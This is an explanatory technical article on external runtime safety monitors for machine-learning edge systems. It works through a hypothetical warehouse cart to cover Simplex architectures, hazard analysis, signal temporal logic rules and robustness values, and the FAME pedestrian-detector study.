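# External safety monitors for edge systems that use machine learning

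## What an external safety monitor does

An edge system is a machine, such as a delivery robot, drone, car or bedside medical device, that runs a learned model on its own hardware. That hardware has limited computing power, memory and energy, and the network link is often too unreliable to pass a hard decision to a larger computer elsewhere. An external safety monitor is a separate component of the system that checks whether certain safety properties still hold while the machine operates, and slows, limits or stops the machine when they do not. A safety property states that something bad never happens, in a form that a finite record of operation can disprove. For example, a single logged collision would disprove "The cart never touches a person while it is moving." "The cart eventually delivers every parcel" is not a safety property, because a missing parcel might still arrive after the log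 ends.

The cart is hypothetical and deliberately simple. It carries goods around a warehouse where people also walk. A neural network uses images from the cart's camera to choose its speed and route. The monitor uses a separate laser scanner instead of the camera. The scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of the cart, and the monitor can override the network's choice of speed.

### Why the model gives no warning

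When conventional programs fail, they often crash or raise an exception that another program can catch. A neural network that receives a useless image still returns an answer in the usual format. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) links this problem to how the models are made. Engineers train the network on examples without fully specifying what it should do, and the limits of its competence stay vague. Its reasoning is hard to trace, and there are far too many possible images to test them all. The network's confidence scores are not a reliable way to detect errors, because a wrong answer can have a high score.

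The software and hardware around the model also fail silently. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma et al., 2026) documents eleven such faults in a detector of AI-generated images that combines five scores from three networks. The worst was a compiler fault on the accelerator chip that turned three of the five scores into NaN ("not a number", the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result). The program that merged the scores treated NaN as missing data, computed a verdict from the other two, and presented it as the agreement of all five. One document scored 1.00 for "AI-generated" on one run and 0.02 on another. In nine of the eleven faults, the program represented a failure as an ordinary output value.

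The count comes from one team's system, which judged images and did not steer anything, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. But the same mechanism can affect the cart. If its obstacle detector fails internally and sends an empty list of obstacles, the route planner receives exactly what a working detector would send from an empty aisle.

Thorough testing before deployment can catch only some of these problems, because a test on a developer's workstation measures a different system from the one that goes into service. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026) cites experiments by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images received different classifications on different mobile devices. Image compression and the camera's own processing contributed to the differences. Muthu, who leads an embedded-software team at a hardware maker and offers no new measurements, adds that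 a driver mismatch can silently disable the accelerator and that heat can slow the processor after long use (thermal throttling).

Tests on the real device close that part of the gap, but they only sample situations, and the warehouse will produce new ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the complete machine behaves correctly, or that it fails safely in conditions nobody foresaw. A monitor has an easier task than a tester because it only has to check whether the cart can still stop at this moment in its current aisle, not whether the network will be right in every aisle it ever meets. This narrows the remaining gap, but only for the properties someone has specified.

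### The monitoring loop

A monitor repeatedly observes the machine and its surroundings, checks the readings against the safety properties, and decides whether to intervene. It intervenes by restricting the machine.

The cart has a top speed of 2.0 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s². Its monitor runs a check every 50 ms. The brakes take effect 0.25 s after something enters the scanner's view. This delay includes the wait for the next check. People in the warehouse walk at up to 1.6 m/s.

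On each pass the monitor reads the wheel speed and the free distance ahead. It then computes how far the cart would travel before standing still. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At full speed, the cart travels 0.50 m during the delay and 1.33 m while braking, so its stopping distance is 1.83 m. When the free distance shrinks to the stopping distance plus a margin, the cart shows critical behaviour, which means that it is breaking a safety property or will break one unless the monitor acts now. The trigger is the condition on which the monitor acts, including any threshold and waiting time.

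Instead of stopping the machine completely, the monitor can throttle it by limiting its speed, force, power, rate of action or authority while it keeps operating. Throttling is especially useful for the cart because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 1.0 m/s the stopping distance is 0.58 m, less than a third of the distance at 2.0 m/s. The monitor takes fresh readings on the next pass and can lift the restriction once the way is clear.

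In *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino describe the KARYON safety kernel, an implementation of such a loop that they built for cooperating vehicles and similar machines. The kernel collects information on whether sensor data are valid and whether they arrive on time. Timing matters because, at 2.0 m/s, a distance reading that was correct when taken can be wrong by 2 m one second later. The kernel compares this information with rules that engineers fixed at design time and selects the highest level of service that the rules allow. In one example, a vehicle may keep a short distance to the object ahead only while the validity of its sensor data is above 70; otherwise the kernel imposes a longer distance. The lowest level uses only components with dependable timing, so the kernel can always fall back to it.

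### Why the monitor sits outside the model

An external safety monitor is a component separate from the learned model, so a different team can develop it later and change it without retraining the model. Many learned models also have their own checks, which Ferreira and colleagues call internal mechanisms. For example, engineers can train a classifier to reject inputs it cannot classify, or run a network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and treat disagreement among the runs as a sign of uncertainty.

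The internal approach is attractive because the prediction and the check can improve together during training and because, in theory, a monitor would need only an accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty. But Ferreira and colleagues found in 2024 that methods with provable accuracy take too long for real-time use, and that the approximations either still require too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. They expected that research might soon change this.

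There is also an objection in principle to using a model's own confidence score to monitor it. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), a blog post on embedded software, gives the rule that one task should not both perform an action and monitor that action for faults, because a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the monitoring wrong too. For example, a smear on the camera lens spoils the cart's view of a person, and the confidence score is computed from the same smeared pixels. Singh and colleagues saw a version of this when three of their five scores, which came from copies of one network with a shared preprocessing step, dropped out together.

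External monitors vary in how separate they are from the network. A program that inspects the network's input images is external by Ferreira and colleagues' definition, but it depends on the same camera as the network. The laser scanner doesn't depend on that camera, but it provides no information about the network. If the network misreads a sign and takes the wrong aisle, the monitor does not respond as long as nobody is in the way. That is the right result for a property about collisions. Detecting the misreading itself requires a check on the model's output, which is a different and harder task.

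### From safety kernels to Simplex

The idea of guarding a large program with a small one comes from computer security, where a security kernel is a small, simple component that guarantees the security of a whole system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could guarantee safety, and concluded that it could rule out certain faults of commission, in which the system does something it should not. A kernel can withhold a dangerous command, but this does not ensure that the system will issue the right one.

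Wika and Knight (1994), in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, developed the idea of a safety kernel alongside their work on an experimental neurosurgical device. They expected the kernel to share the machine with a good deal of unreliable software, and saw its small size as an advantage because engineers can verify properties of a small kernel more easily than properties of all the application code. A related dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, drew on case studies of the Magnetic Stereotaxis System for brain surgery and the University of Virginia's reactor. It found that a kernel can enforce policies about a device's operation even when certain other components fail.

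The Simplex architecture paired a safety monitor with a trusted controller that could take over. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses factories whose managers were afraid to update the control software because a faulty update could halt production. Running three copies of a program and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem, because two old copies would outvote one upgraded copy, and a bug shared by two upgraded copies would win the vote. Simplex instead allowed the controllers to differ, provided that each kept the plant within the same safety limits. If a new controller broke the limits, the trusted one took over. In a demonstration, audience members could insert arbitrary bugs into the program that balanced an inverted pendulum. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve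 the balancing but never degrade it.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a simpler example, sorting a list. A fast sorting program is too complex to verify, while a slow one has been proved correct. The fast program runs first. It may rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and a verified checker then confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

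A control command is harder to check than a list because often nobody can establish whether it is correct. Sha instead checks whether the resulting state would still lie within the stability margin. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others, whether or not they are good. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that follows the older control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the general pattern as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

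Simplex now has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a trusted fallback and a decision module that switches between them. The fallback is simpler and takes over when the decision module restricts or disconnects the learned component. On the cart, the network is the untrusted controller, braking to a standstill is the fallback, and the monitor is the decision module. Standing still in an aisle is normally a safe state, a condition in which the cart can remain without unacceptable risk. The monitor must switch while the cart is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) shows that working out this set is much of the difficulty, but it recommends Simplex for real-time systems with scarce resources because some alternatives need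 much more computation.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put the neural network, the monitor and the fallback on a single chip. The network ran under a general-purpose operating system, and the monitor and fallback ran in an isolated partition. The network was normally in control. When the monitor detected danger, it switched control to the fallback, and it switched back once it classified the state as safe again. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, and report that the fallback prevented faults that the network would have caused. Tests on two laboratory machines are modest evidence, and they warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. Still, the rover resembles the cart. Its monitor enforces limits of the kind one would set for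 speed and distance to obstacles, because equations that cover every unsafe situation are hard to write.

Recent work has also extended the idea from control to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs learned perception with a safety layer and lets the two cooperate, whereas the older designs mostly just switched between components.

### The four outcomes of a check

Each check on the cart has one of four outcomes. If the situation is dangerous and the monitor triggers in time, it has caught the hazard. If it triggers too late or not at all, the result is a missed hazard. A trigger when no intervention was needed is a false alarm. The fourth outcome, which should be by far the most common, is that the situation is safe and the monitor does not trigger.

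Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that, in the simplest case, come straight from these counts. Safety gain is the share of all cases that are dangerous and caught. Residual hazard is the share that are dangerous and missed, and availability cost is the share that are safe but rejected. Suppose that engineers replay 1,000 recorded situations from the warehouse, 40 of them dangerous, with three different arrangements:

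| Arrangement | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Left alone | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 40 | 0 | 960 | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Laser monitor | 34 | 6 | 48 | 912 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Monitor that always stops the cart | 40 | 0 | 960 | 0 | 4.0% | 0% | 96.0% |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 4.0% in every row, which is the hazard of the cart with no monitor. The monitor that always stops the cart is perfect by both measures, but it prevents the cart from delivering anything. A supplier who reports only the share of hazards caught therefore gives very little information about the monitor. The laser monitor catches 85% of the dangerous situations and interrupts only 5% of the safe ones, but safe situations are so much more frequent that 48 of its 82 interventions are false alarms.

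This count treats all missed hazards as equally bad and all false alarms as equally disruptive. Guerin and colleagues avoid that assumption in their general definitions, which compare the safety and useful work that result from each prediction with and without the monitor. They average over the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions engineers designed the system for.

A monitor's results can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured by detector errors or by accidents. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector, an emergency brake and a monitor that looked for poor image contrast and implausible jumps between frames. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke or sun flare in the images. Measured by detector errors, the monitor did well, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Measured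 by accidents, it prevented half of those that occurred without it, in 15% of runs, but reduced availability by 80%. The loss of availability was much larger in the second measurement because any trigger, including an early false alarm, stopped the car for the rest of the run.

### When a monitor can help

A monitor can reduce risk only if the danger is observable, the monitor detects it in time, and a safer action exists. Sha and colleagues assumed part of this when they designed Simplex, namely that the states of the plant are observable and controllable. That assumption is often reasonable on a factory line, but engineers have to establish it for each hazard when a machine moves among people.

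A monitor can respond only to dangers that appear in its own readings. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues that is almost identical to the cart, a monitor for an industrial mobile robot covers the goal of not hitting anyone by comparing braking distance with the laser's distance to the nearest obstacle. But if the laser scans only a single plane at ankle height, it won't detect a load that juts out from a shelf at chest height, and no threshold will make the monitor respond to it.

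The monitor must act early enough for the cart to stop in time. Suppose someone steps out from behind a rack 1.5 m in front of the cart and stands still. At 2.0 m/s the cart needs 1.83 m to stop, so it hits the person even if the monitor triggers as soon as it can. At 1.0 m/s it stops with about 0.9 m to spare. The monitor therefore needs to slow the cart before it reaches the end of the rack, while the scanner still can't detect anyone behind it. If the person keeps walking towards the cart, they cover about 2.5 m in the 1.58 s it takes to stop from full speed, so the two must be nearly 4.4 m apart when the person comes into view.

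**A safer action.** Stopping is usually safer for the cart than driving on, though not everywhere. For example, it shouldn't stop directly in front of a fire door during an evacuation. For a drone, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that rejects emergency landing sites for a drone over a city. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone cuts its motors and parachutes down from wherever it is, perhaps onto a road. When the monitor rejected good sites, its safety gain was sometimes negative, meaning the drone would have been safer without it.

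## Turning hazards into properties the monitor can check

A monitor enforces only the properties engineers have written for it. To write a property, engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong. From it they derive a safety objective, which states in words what must never happen, and then they translate that objective into a condition on quantities the monitor can measure.

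### From hazard analysis to a measurable condition

In a hazard analysis, engineers examine a system piece by piece. In the method from *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), an analyst applies guide words such as "no", "late" or "more" to every element of the diagrams that describe the robot's tasks, messages and states. On the cart, one element is the speed command that the network sends to the motors. For this element, "no" could mean a command that never arrives, "late" a command to slow down that arrives when the person is already close, and "more" a speed that is too high. The analyst records causes, consequences and recommendations for each deviation in tables, then uses the tables to list the hazards and the hypotheses that the analysis depends on. The method is simple to learn, but deciding which deviations are real hazards, and in how much detail to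 describe them, takes a lot of expertise.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the losses engineers want to avoid, such as death or property damage. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) uses it to design monitors. The analyst works back from the losses to hazards and unsafe control actions, which are commands that are dangerous in a particular context. For example, "Hold 2.0 m/s" is harmless in an empty aisle but unsafe when somebody is standing 2 m ahead. Writing down the context shows which quantities the monitor will have to measure, in this case speed and distance.

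Some fields already have documents that contain part of what a monitor specification needs. Schirmer (2026), in a thesis on monitoring drones, shows how aviation safety documents map to monitor specifications. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) starts from hospital care plans, which contain permitted ranges, time windows and a fixed order of actions. For example, a drug's expected effect must appear between a minimum and a maximum time after the patient takes it.

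For the cart, the analysis leads to the objective "The cart must not hit a person." The monitor can't evaluate this objective as written. A bumper switch could detect a collision only after it happened, so the engineers have to replace "hit" and "person" with measurements that change early enough to prevent one.

The monitor cannot read a person's distance directly from a camera image, although people are easy to recognise in one. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million brightness values. These values change when a lamp fails or someone puts on a dark jacket, and a life-size poster of a person can produce nearly the same values as a person. To get from the pixels to "a person at 2.4 m", the monitor would need another recognition program, in practice another neural network, with the weaknesses that made the monitor necessary. Ferreira and colleagues therefore call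 it infeasible to check such an objective on raw pixels.

The laser scanner uses reflected light to measure the distance to the nearest surface. Its output is already in metres, so the monitor needs only a single comparison. However, a person and a pallet at 2.4 m produce the same reading. Ferreira and colleagues discuss a car's emergency braking system, which should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car nearly useless. A cart that slows down near a pallet loses only a few seconds, which a warehouse can usually tolerate. The cart's engineers can therefore replace "a person" with "anything in the scanner's forward field" and accept the extra false alarms.

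Where the drawbacks of that substitution are too great, the monitor has to check the learned model itself. Hazard analysis can still narrow what it has to check. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and others on an obstacle detector whose errors were dangerous only at certain combinations of speed and distance. A rule about the detector could then apply only in those situations.

The cart's engineers decide that whenever a person is nearer than 2.5 m, speed must fall to 0.5 m/s within 1.3 s. The monitor checks every 50 ms, so this limit equals 26 checks. The monitor treats anything the scanner detects ahead as a person.

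### What to record for each condition

A threshold alone is not a complete specification. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run learned models, lists five things to specify for every monitored condition: the assumption it checks, the signal and its update rate, the decision rule, the response with its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the alarm. For three of the cart's conditions, the entries might be:

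| | Slowing near obstacles | Fresh scanner data | Working brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption checked | The cart slows down for anything close ahead | The distance reading describes the aisle as it is now | The brakes achieve 1.5 m/s² |
| Signal and update rate | Scanner distance and wheel speed, every 50 ms | Time stamp of the latest scan, every 50 ms | Wheel speed while braking, every 50 ms |
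| Decision rule | Alarm if the distance is below 2.5 m and speed does not fall to 0.5 m/s within 1.3 s | Alarm if the scan is more than 0.1 s old | Alarm if average braking in a full stop is below 1.5 m/s² |
| Response and deadline | Brake to a standstill; send the command within one check | Brake to a standstill; send the command within one check | Limit speed to 1.0 m/s before the cart moves off again |
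| Who may clear the alarm | Shift supervisor, after reading the log | Technician, after testing the scanner | Technician, after a brake test |

The second and third columns exist because of the first. The slowing rule can't be relied on if the distance is out of date, and its deadline assumes working brakes. The hazard analysis rests on these and other assumptions, and the monitor can check only some of them while the cart is driving. For instance, no signal on the cart shows whether everyone in the aisle is tall enough to cross the plane of the laser.

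The record should include a deadline for the response because a correct alarm is useless once no safe action remains. The last row prevents a hurried worker from clearing a scanner fault by switching the cart off and on again. Someone must also have the authority to change the rules. In the hospital design, staff translate the care plans into formal rules away from the robot and send them to it at the start of each session. The robot can evaluate the rules but can't write or alter them, so the clinicians remain in charge of their content.

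### What a finite record can settle

Some well-formed conditions can't be judged during operation, however good the sensors are, because the monitor only has the record up to the present. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) therefore allow a monitor three verdicts. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the property, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. A verdict of true or false is permanent, because a longer record can't undo what has already happened.

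As the collision and parcel examples showed, a finite record can disprove a safety property but not a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. Bollig calls a property co-safety if every run that satisfies it has a finite beginning that already guarantees this. The differences show up in a few statements about the cart:

| Statement | Can a finite record disprove it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
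|---|---|---|
| The cart never touches a person while moving | Yes | No |
| The cart eventually reaches its charger | No | Yes |
| The cart returns to its charger again and again, forever | No | No |
| After this warning, the cart slows to 0.5 m/s within 1.3 s | Yes | Yes |

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) notes that, in practice, safety is easy to monitor and liveness is not. A monitor for the third statement would output "unknown" for as long as the cart existed. Engineers who care about charging have to write a different requirement, such as "The cart never drives for more than eight hours without charging", which a single long shift can disprove. Similarly, no monitor can refute "speed must eventually fall", but "speed must fall within 1.3 s" is a safety property. Adding a deadline is the standard way to turn a liveness requirement into one that a monitor can check.

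In Bollig's definition, a property is monitorable if every record has at least one continuation that would settle whether the property holds, but the machine may never produce that continuation. For this reason, *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) arranges several versions of monitorability into a hierarchy. For a safety monitor, it matters more whether every dangerous violation leads to a verdict, and how soon.

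The table also applies only if the monitor observes everything the statement mentions. Bollig gives small examples of systems in which it does not. In one, a hidden error leaves no trace in the signals, so no monitor can detect it. In another, the error always shows up eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. A theoretically correct monitor for that system is useless on a cart because it may detect the error too late. For example, if the brake fluid leaks slowly and wheel speed is the only available signal, the fault becomes visible the next time the cart brakes hard, which may not be until the next day. The engineers can limit the delay by adding a pressure sensor or scheduling a brake test every morning.

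### Writing and running the slowing rule

Temporal logic is a notation in which words such as "always" and "within" have exact meanings. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic, works on sequences of true-or-false observations. Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 to add measured quantities and time limits. Its basic building block is a comparison between a measurement and a threshold. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) uses a robot's distance to the nearest obstacle as an example. With *d* for the distance in metres and *v* for the speed in metres per second, the cart's rule is:

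G ( *d* < 2.5 → F[0, 1.3] *v* ≤ 0.5 )

G means "at all times", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0, 1.3] means "at some point from now until 1.3 s from now". The whole formula means that whenever something is nearer than 2.5 m, the speed is at most 0.5 m/s at some point within the next 1.3 s.

The monitor can't evaluate this formula at the moment it applies, because the formula refers to the future. RTAMT, a software library that generates monitors from STL formulas (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), postpones the evaluation to the end of the time window and rewrites the rule in terms of the past. At every check, the rewritten rule requires that if something was nearer than 2.5 m exactly 26 checks ago, the speed has been at or below 0.5 m/s in at least one check since then.

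A direct implementation would store the last 27 checks. The cart's monitor can manage with one counter, which it updates at each check:

1. If the speed is at most 0.5 m/s, switch the counter off.
2. Otherwise, if the counter is running, add one.
3. Otherwise, if the distance is below 2.5 m, start the counter at 0.
4. If the counter stands at 26, report a breach.

This works because the cart meets every pending deadline as soon as it is slow enough. Until then, each check that finds an obstacle nearby adds a deadline, but the new deadline is always later than the oldest one, so the monitor only has to track the oldest.

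In the following invented trace, a person is standing still in the aisle, and the network starts braking later than it should. The brakes take hold at check 9.

| Check | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Counter | Verdict on this approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.00 | off | nothing to judge |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.00 | 0 | unknown |
| 9 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 8 | unknown |
| 17 | 0.97 | 1.40 | 16 | unknown |
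| 27 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 26 | breach |
| 29 | 0.40 | 0.50 | off | breach stands |

If the cart keeps braking, it stops about 0.3 m from the person. Nobody is hurt, but the cart has broken the rule, and slowing to 0.5 m/s two checks late doesn't change the verdict. A rule with a safety margin should work this way, because the log records late braking before anyone is injured.

Running the rule by hand also shows that the formula only requires the speed to fall to 0.5 m/s once. With someone still standing nearby, the cart could speed up again and slow to 0.5 m/s just before each new deadline without breaking the rule. Engineers who want the cart to stay slow need a different rule, which requires the speed to be at most 0.5 m/s whenever something has been nearer than 2.5 m throughout the last 1.3 s. That rule also needs just one counter. The original rule is also stricter than some readers would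 expect. If the person steps back after a second, the counter keeps running, because the formula makes no exception for people who leave.

### Robustness values

A pass-or-fail verdict does not distinguish a cart that is slightly too fast from one that never brakes. STL can also produce a robustness value. Its sign gives the verdict, and its size gives the distance from the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. A run whose output peaks 0.048 below the limit has a robustness of +0.048, and one that peaks 0.198 above it has a robustness of −0.198.

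For longer formulas, the calculation combines the values of the parts. "And" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "at some point" takes the largest value in its window. The cart's rule is equivalent to "at all times, either nothing is near, or the cart slows down in time". At check 1 of the trace, the value of the distance part is 2.45 − 2.50 = −0.05. The speed part depends on the lowest speed in the window, 0.65 m/s at check 27, so its value is 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15. "Or" takes the larger of these two values, −0.05.

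That result is misleading. It compares metres with metres per second, and it makes the breach look small because the person was only 5 cm inside the limit, so the smallest change that would have prevented it was moving the person. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library offers a variant, output robustness, that treats some signals as given inputs and measures only the system's reaction to them. With distance as an input and speed as an output, the value at check 1 is −0.15 m/s, the amount by which the cart was too fast at the deadline. If the brakes had taken hold at check 6 and stayed on, the cart would have reached 0.425 m/s by the deadline, for a value of +0.075 m/s. It would have dropped to 0.5 m/s at check 26, one check before time ran out. STL has a separate measure, temporal robustness, for this margin against delays.

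Such a value is more informative than a yes or no. The hospital monitor, for example, uses graded margins to rank its alerts by severity. On the cart, a maintenance team could watch the margin shrink from week to week as the brake pads wear. But the margin takes more work to compute than the verdict, because the monitor has to track the lowest speed in a moving window, which a single counter can't do.

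Until the window closes, no single value is correct. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) therefore calculate an interval from the worst to the best value that any continuation could produce. At check 17, the lowest speed so far is 1.40 m/s. The output robustness will be −0.90 if the cart never gets any slower and +0.50 if it stops. The interval shrinks as readings arrive, and by check 27 it has narrowed to the single value −0.15. The verdict is certain once the whole interval lies on one side of zero. Deshmukh and colleagues used this to end computer simulations early, saving 10–20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments. Their algorithm also avoids storing the whole record, which they consider impractical on embedded hardware.

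### Acting before the deadline

In the trace, the monitor reports the breach at check 27, when the cart is 0.46 m from the person. This is far too late for preventing collisions. If the person is walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s, they collide about 0.7 s after check 1, even if the cart brakes as promptly as it can. The cart is then moving at about 1.3 m/s, the counter is at 14 and the verdict is "unknown", so the cart hits the person without having broken the rule.

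Part of the remedy is to account for the cart's physical limits. The interval at check 17 allowed for the cart stopping instantly, but it can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s². At that rate, slowing from 2.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s takes 1.0 s, or 20 checks. By check 8 the brakes haven't taken effect and only 19 checks remain before the deadline, so the breach is already certain 0.95 s before the monitor reports it. A brake command can take up to 0.25 s to have an effect, so the monitor has to send it by check 2 to prevent the breach. If the network hasn't started to brake by then, the cart is showing critical behaviour and the monitor has to take over.

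However, even perfect compliance doesn't protect the person who is walking. To protect them, the monitor needs a condition that triggers earlier, such as the stopping-distance check with an allowance for the person's approach.

SMOF, a method for writing safety rules for robots, builds this early condition into the specification. Masson (2016) illustrates it with a mobile robot whose arm must be folded whenever its platform moves faster than some speed *V*. States with the arm out and the speed above *V* are catastrophic. The engineer adds a margin below *V*, which creates warning states between the safe and catastrophic ones, such as "arm out, speed just under *V*". Safety rules attach interventions to the warning states, so the monitor acts while the robot is still within the limit. The cart's engineers would apply the slowing rule similarly. They would trigger the brakes on an earlier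 condition and use the deadline to judge the network's behaviour and find late braking in the logs.

### The FAME study

The cart's rules don't depend on the network's output. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote rules that do, which is harder. Their framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), covers every step from hazard analysis to a running monitor. They tested it on a simulated car that had to detect pedestrians with a camera and YOLOv4, a widely used object detector.

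They derived candidate properties from the safety goals and gave each one explicit limits on time and size. To stress-test the properties, they simulated sensors that dropped out, saturated or drifted, added rain, fog, glare and obstructions, and shifted the images away from the training data, all within the operational design domain (ODD). Each violation was either a false alarm, which meant the property was too strict, or a real hazard. They adjusted thresholds and time windows to reduce false alarms while still detecting the real hazards.

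To keep the formulas traceable, Yang and Wang used English sentence templates, each with a fixed translation into a formula. One template, "If C holds, then within Δt, R must hold", has the same form as the cart's slowing rule. For the experiment, they used a template about sustained confidence. It required any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it remained in that area. The monitor, which they generated with RTAMT, used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needed and less than 1 MB of memory.

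In 100 ordinary driving scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms, though with a sample this small the true rate could still be a few per cent. In 100 difficult scenarios, the detector failed the requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these silent failures, or 93.5%. In one, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the confidence score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, low sun blinded the camera as the car turned a corner, and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row.

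The length of the time window matters. Three weak frames break a 90% requirement only if the window contains fewer than 30 frames. With a longer window, the monitor would have missed the mailbox case, and with a very short one it would react to every flicker.

In both misses, the detector found the pedestrian but labelled the person as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the wrong label also switched off the rule. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, and they propose a new rule that the network must not label an actual pedestrian as a statue. This is easy to check in a simulator, which stores each object's true class, but no signal on a road provides that information. A rule for the road would need to use something measurable, for example that an object labelled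 as a statue must not move, and it would still miss a person standing still. The cart's distance rule avoids this mistake because it ignores labels, but it makes the cart slow down for statues.

The 93.5% mainly measures how well the monitor recognises breaches of its own rule, because Yang and Wang counted failures of the detector against the requirement that the monitor was built to check. It doesn't measure how many collisions an intervention would have prevented. They credit the tuning for the lack of false alarms but don't say whether they tuned on scenarios separate from the ones in the test. They acknowledge that they tried one family of rules on one type of network in one simulated setting. The study is good evidence that engineers can turn a safety goal into a lightweight, working monitor, but weaker evidence of how much safer the monitor makes the car.

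### How specifications go wrong

The most dangerous mistake is to leave out a hazard. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, describes it as an inherent problem that monitors may not recognise anything beyond their specification. The cart's rules so far cover only what is in front of it, so it could run someone over while reversing out of a loading bay without breaking any of them, and the log would show no violations. Logic can't reveal the omission, so engineers have to check the hazard tables for rows without a rule. They can also learn from operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording not just accidents but also near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections, which often point to a weakness before anyone is hurt.

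Other specifications name the right hazard but in terms that nobody can measure. Yang and Wang show how to sharpen such a specification in stages. A monitor cannot check "Detect pedestrians reliably", and "Confidence should be high for nearby pedestrians" is hardly better. Their final version requires the confidence score to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 s whenever a pedestrian is nearer than 30 m. This version gives a number for each condition, but "pedestrian" still means whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian. Engineers can test a finished rule by writing the name of a signal next to each noun. If a signal comes from the component being monitored, or if there is no signal, they need another sensor or a different rule.

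A correct rule can also fail because its input is stale. Suppose the scanner's software freezes and keeps repeating its last reading, 3.0 m. The distance never drops below 2.5 m, so the counter never starts, and the rule holds however fast the cart drives. The ordinary robustness value stays at +0.5. Output robustness is infinite when the inputs never test the rule, so engineers who read the logs can tell an untested rule from a satisfied one. But an infinite value is also normal in an empty aisle, so it can't serve as an alarm. The freshness condition in the table catches the frozen scanner unless the software attaches new time stamps to old readings. To cover that case, the monitor can compare the scanner's readings with the wheel speed. At 2.0 m/s, the distance to a stationary object ahead should shrink by 0.1 m between checks.

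Rules that are sensible on their own can also contradict each other. Suppose the warehouse also requires the cart to clear the 4 m in front of the fire door within 5 s of the fire alarm sounding. If someone is walking slowly ahead of the cart, the slowing rule limits it to 0.5 m/s, so clearing the 4 m takes 8 s and the monitor has to break one of the rules. To find such conflicts during design, LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory behind SMOF, uses a model checker, a program that works through every state a model of the system can reach. An engineer describes what the monitor can observe and which interventions it has, and the tool searches for rules that prevent every catastrophic state and still let the robot do its work.

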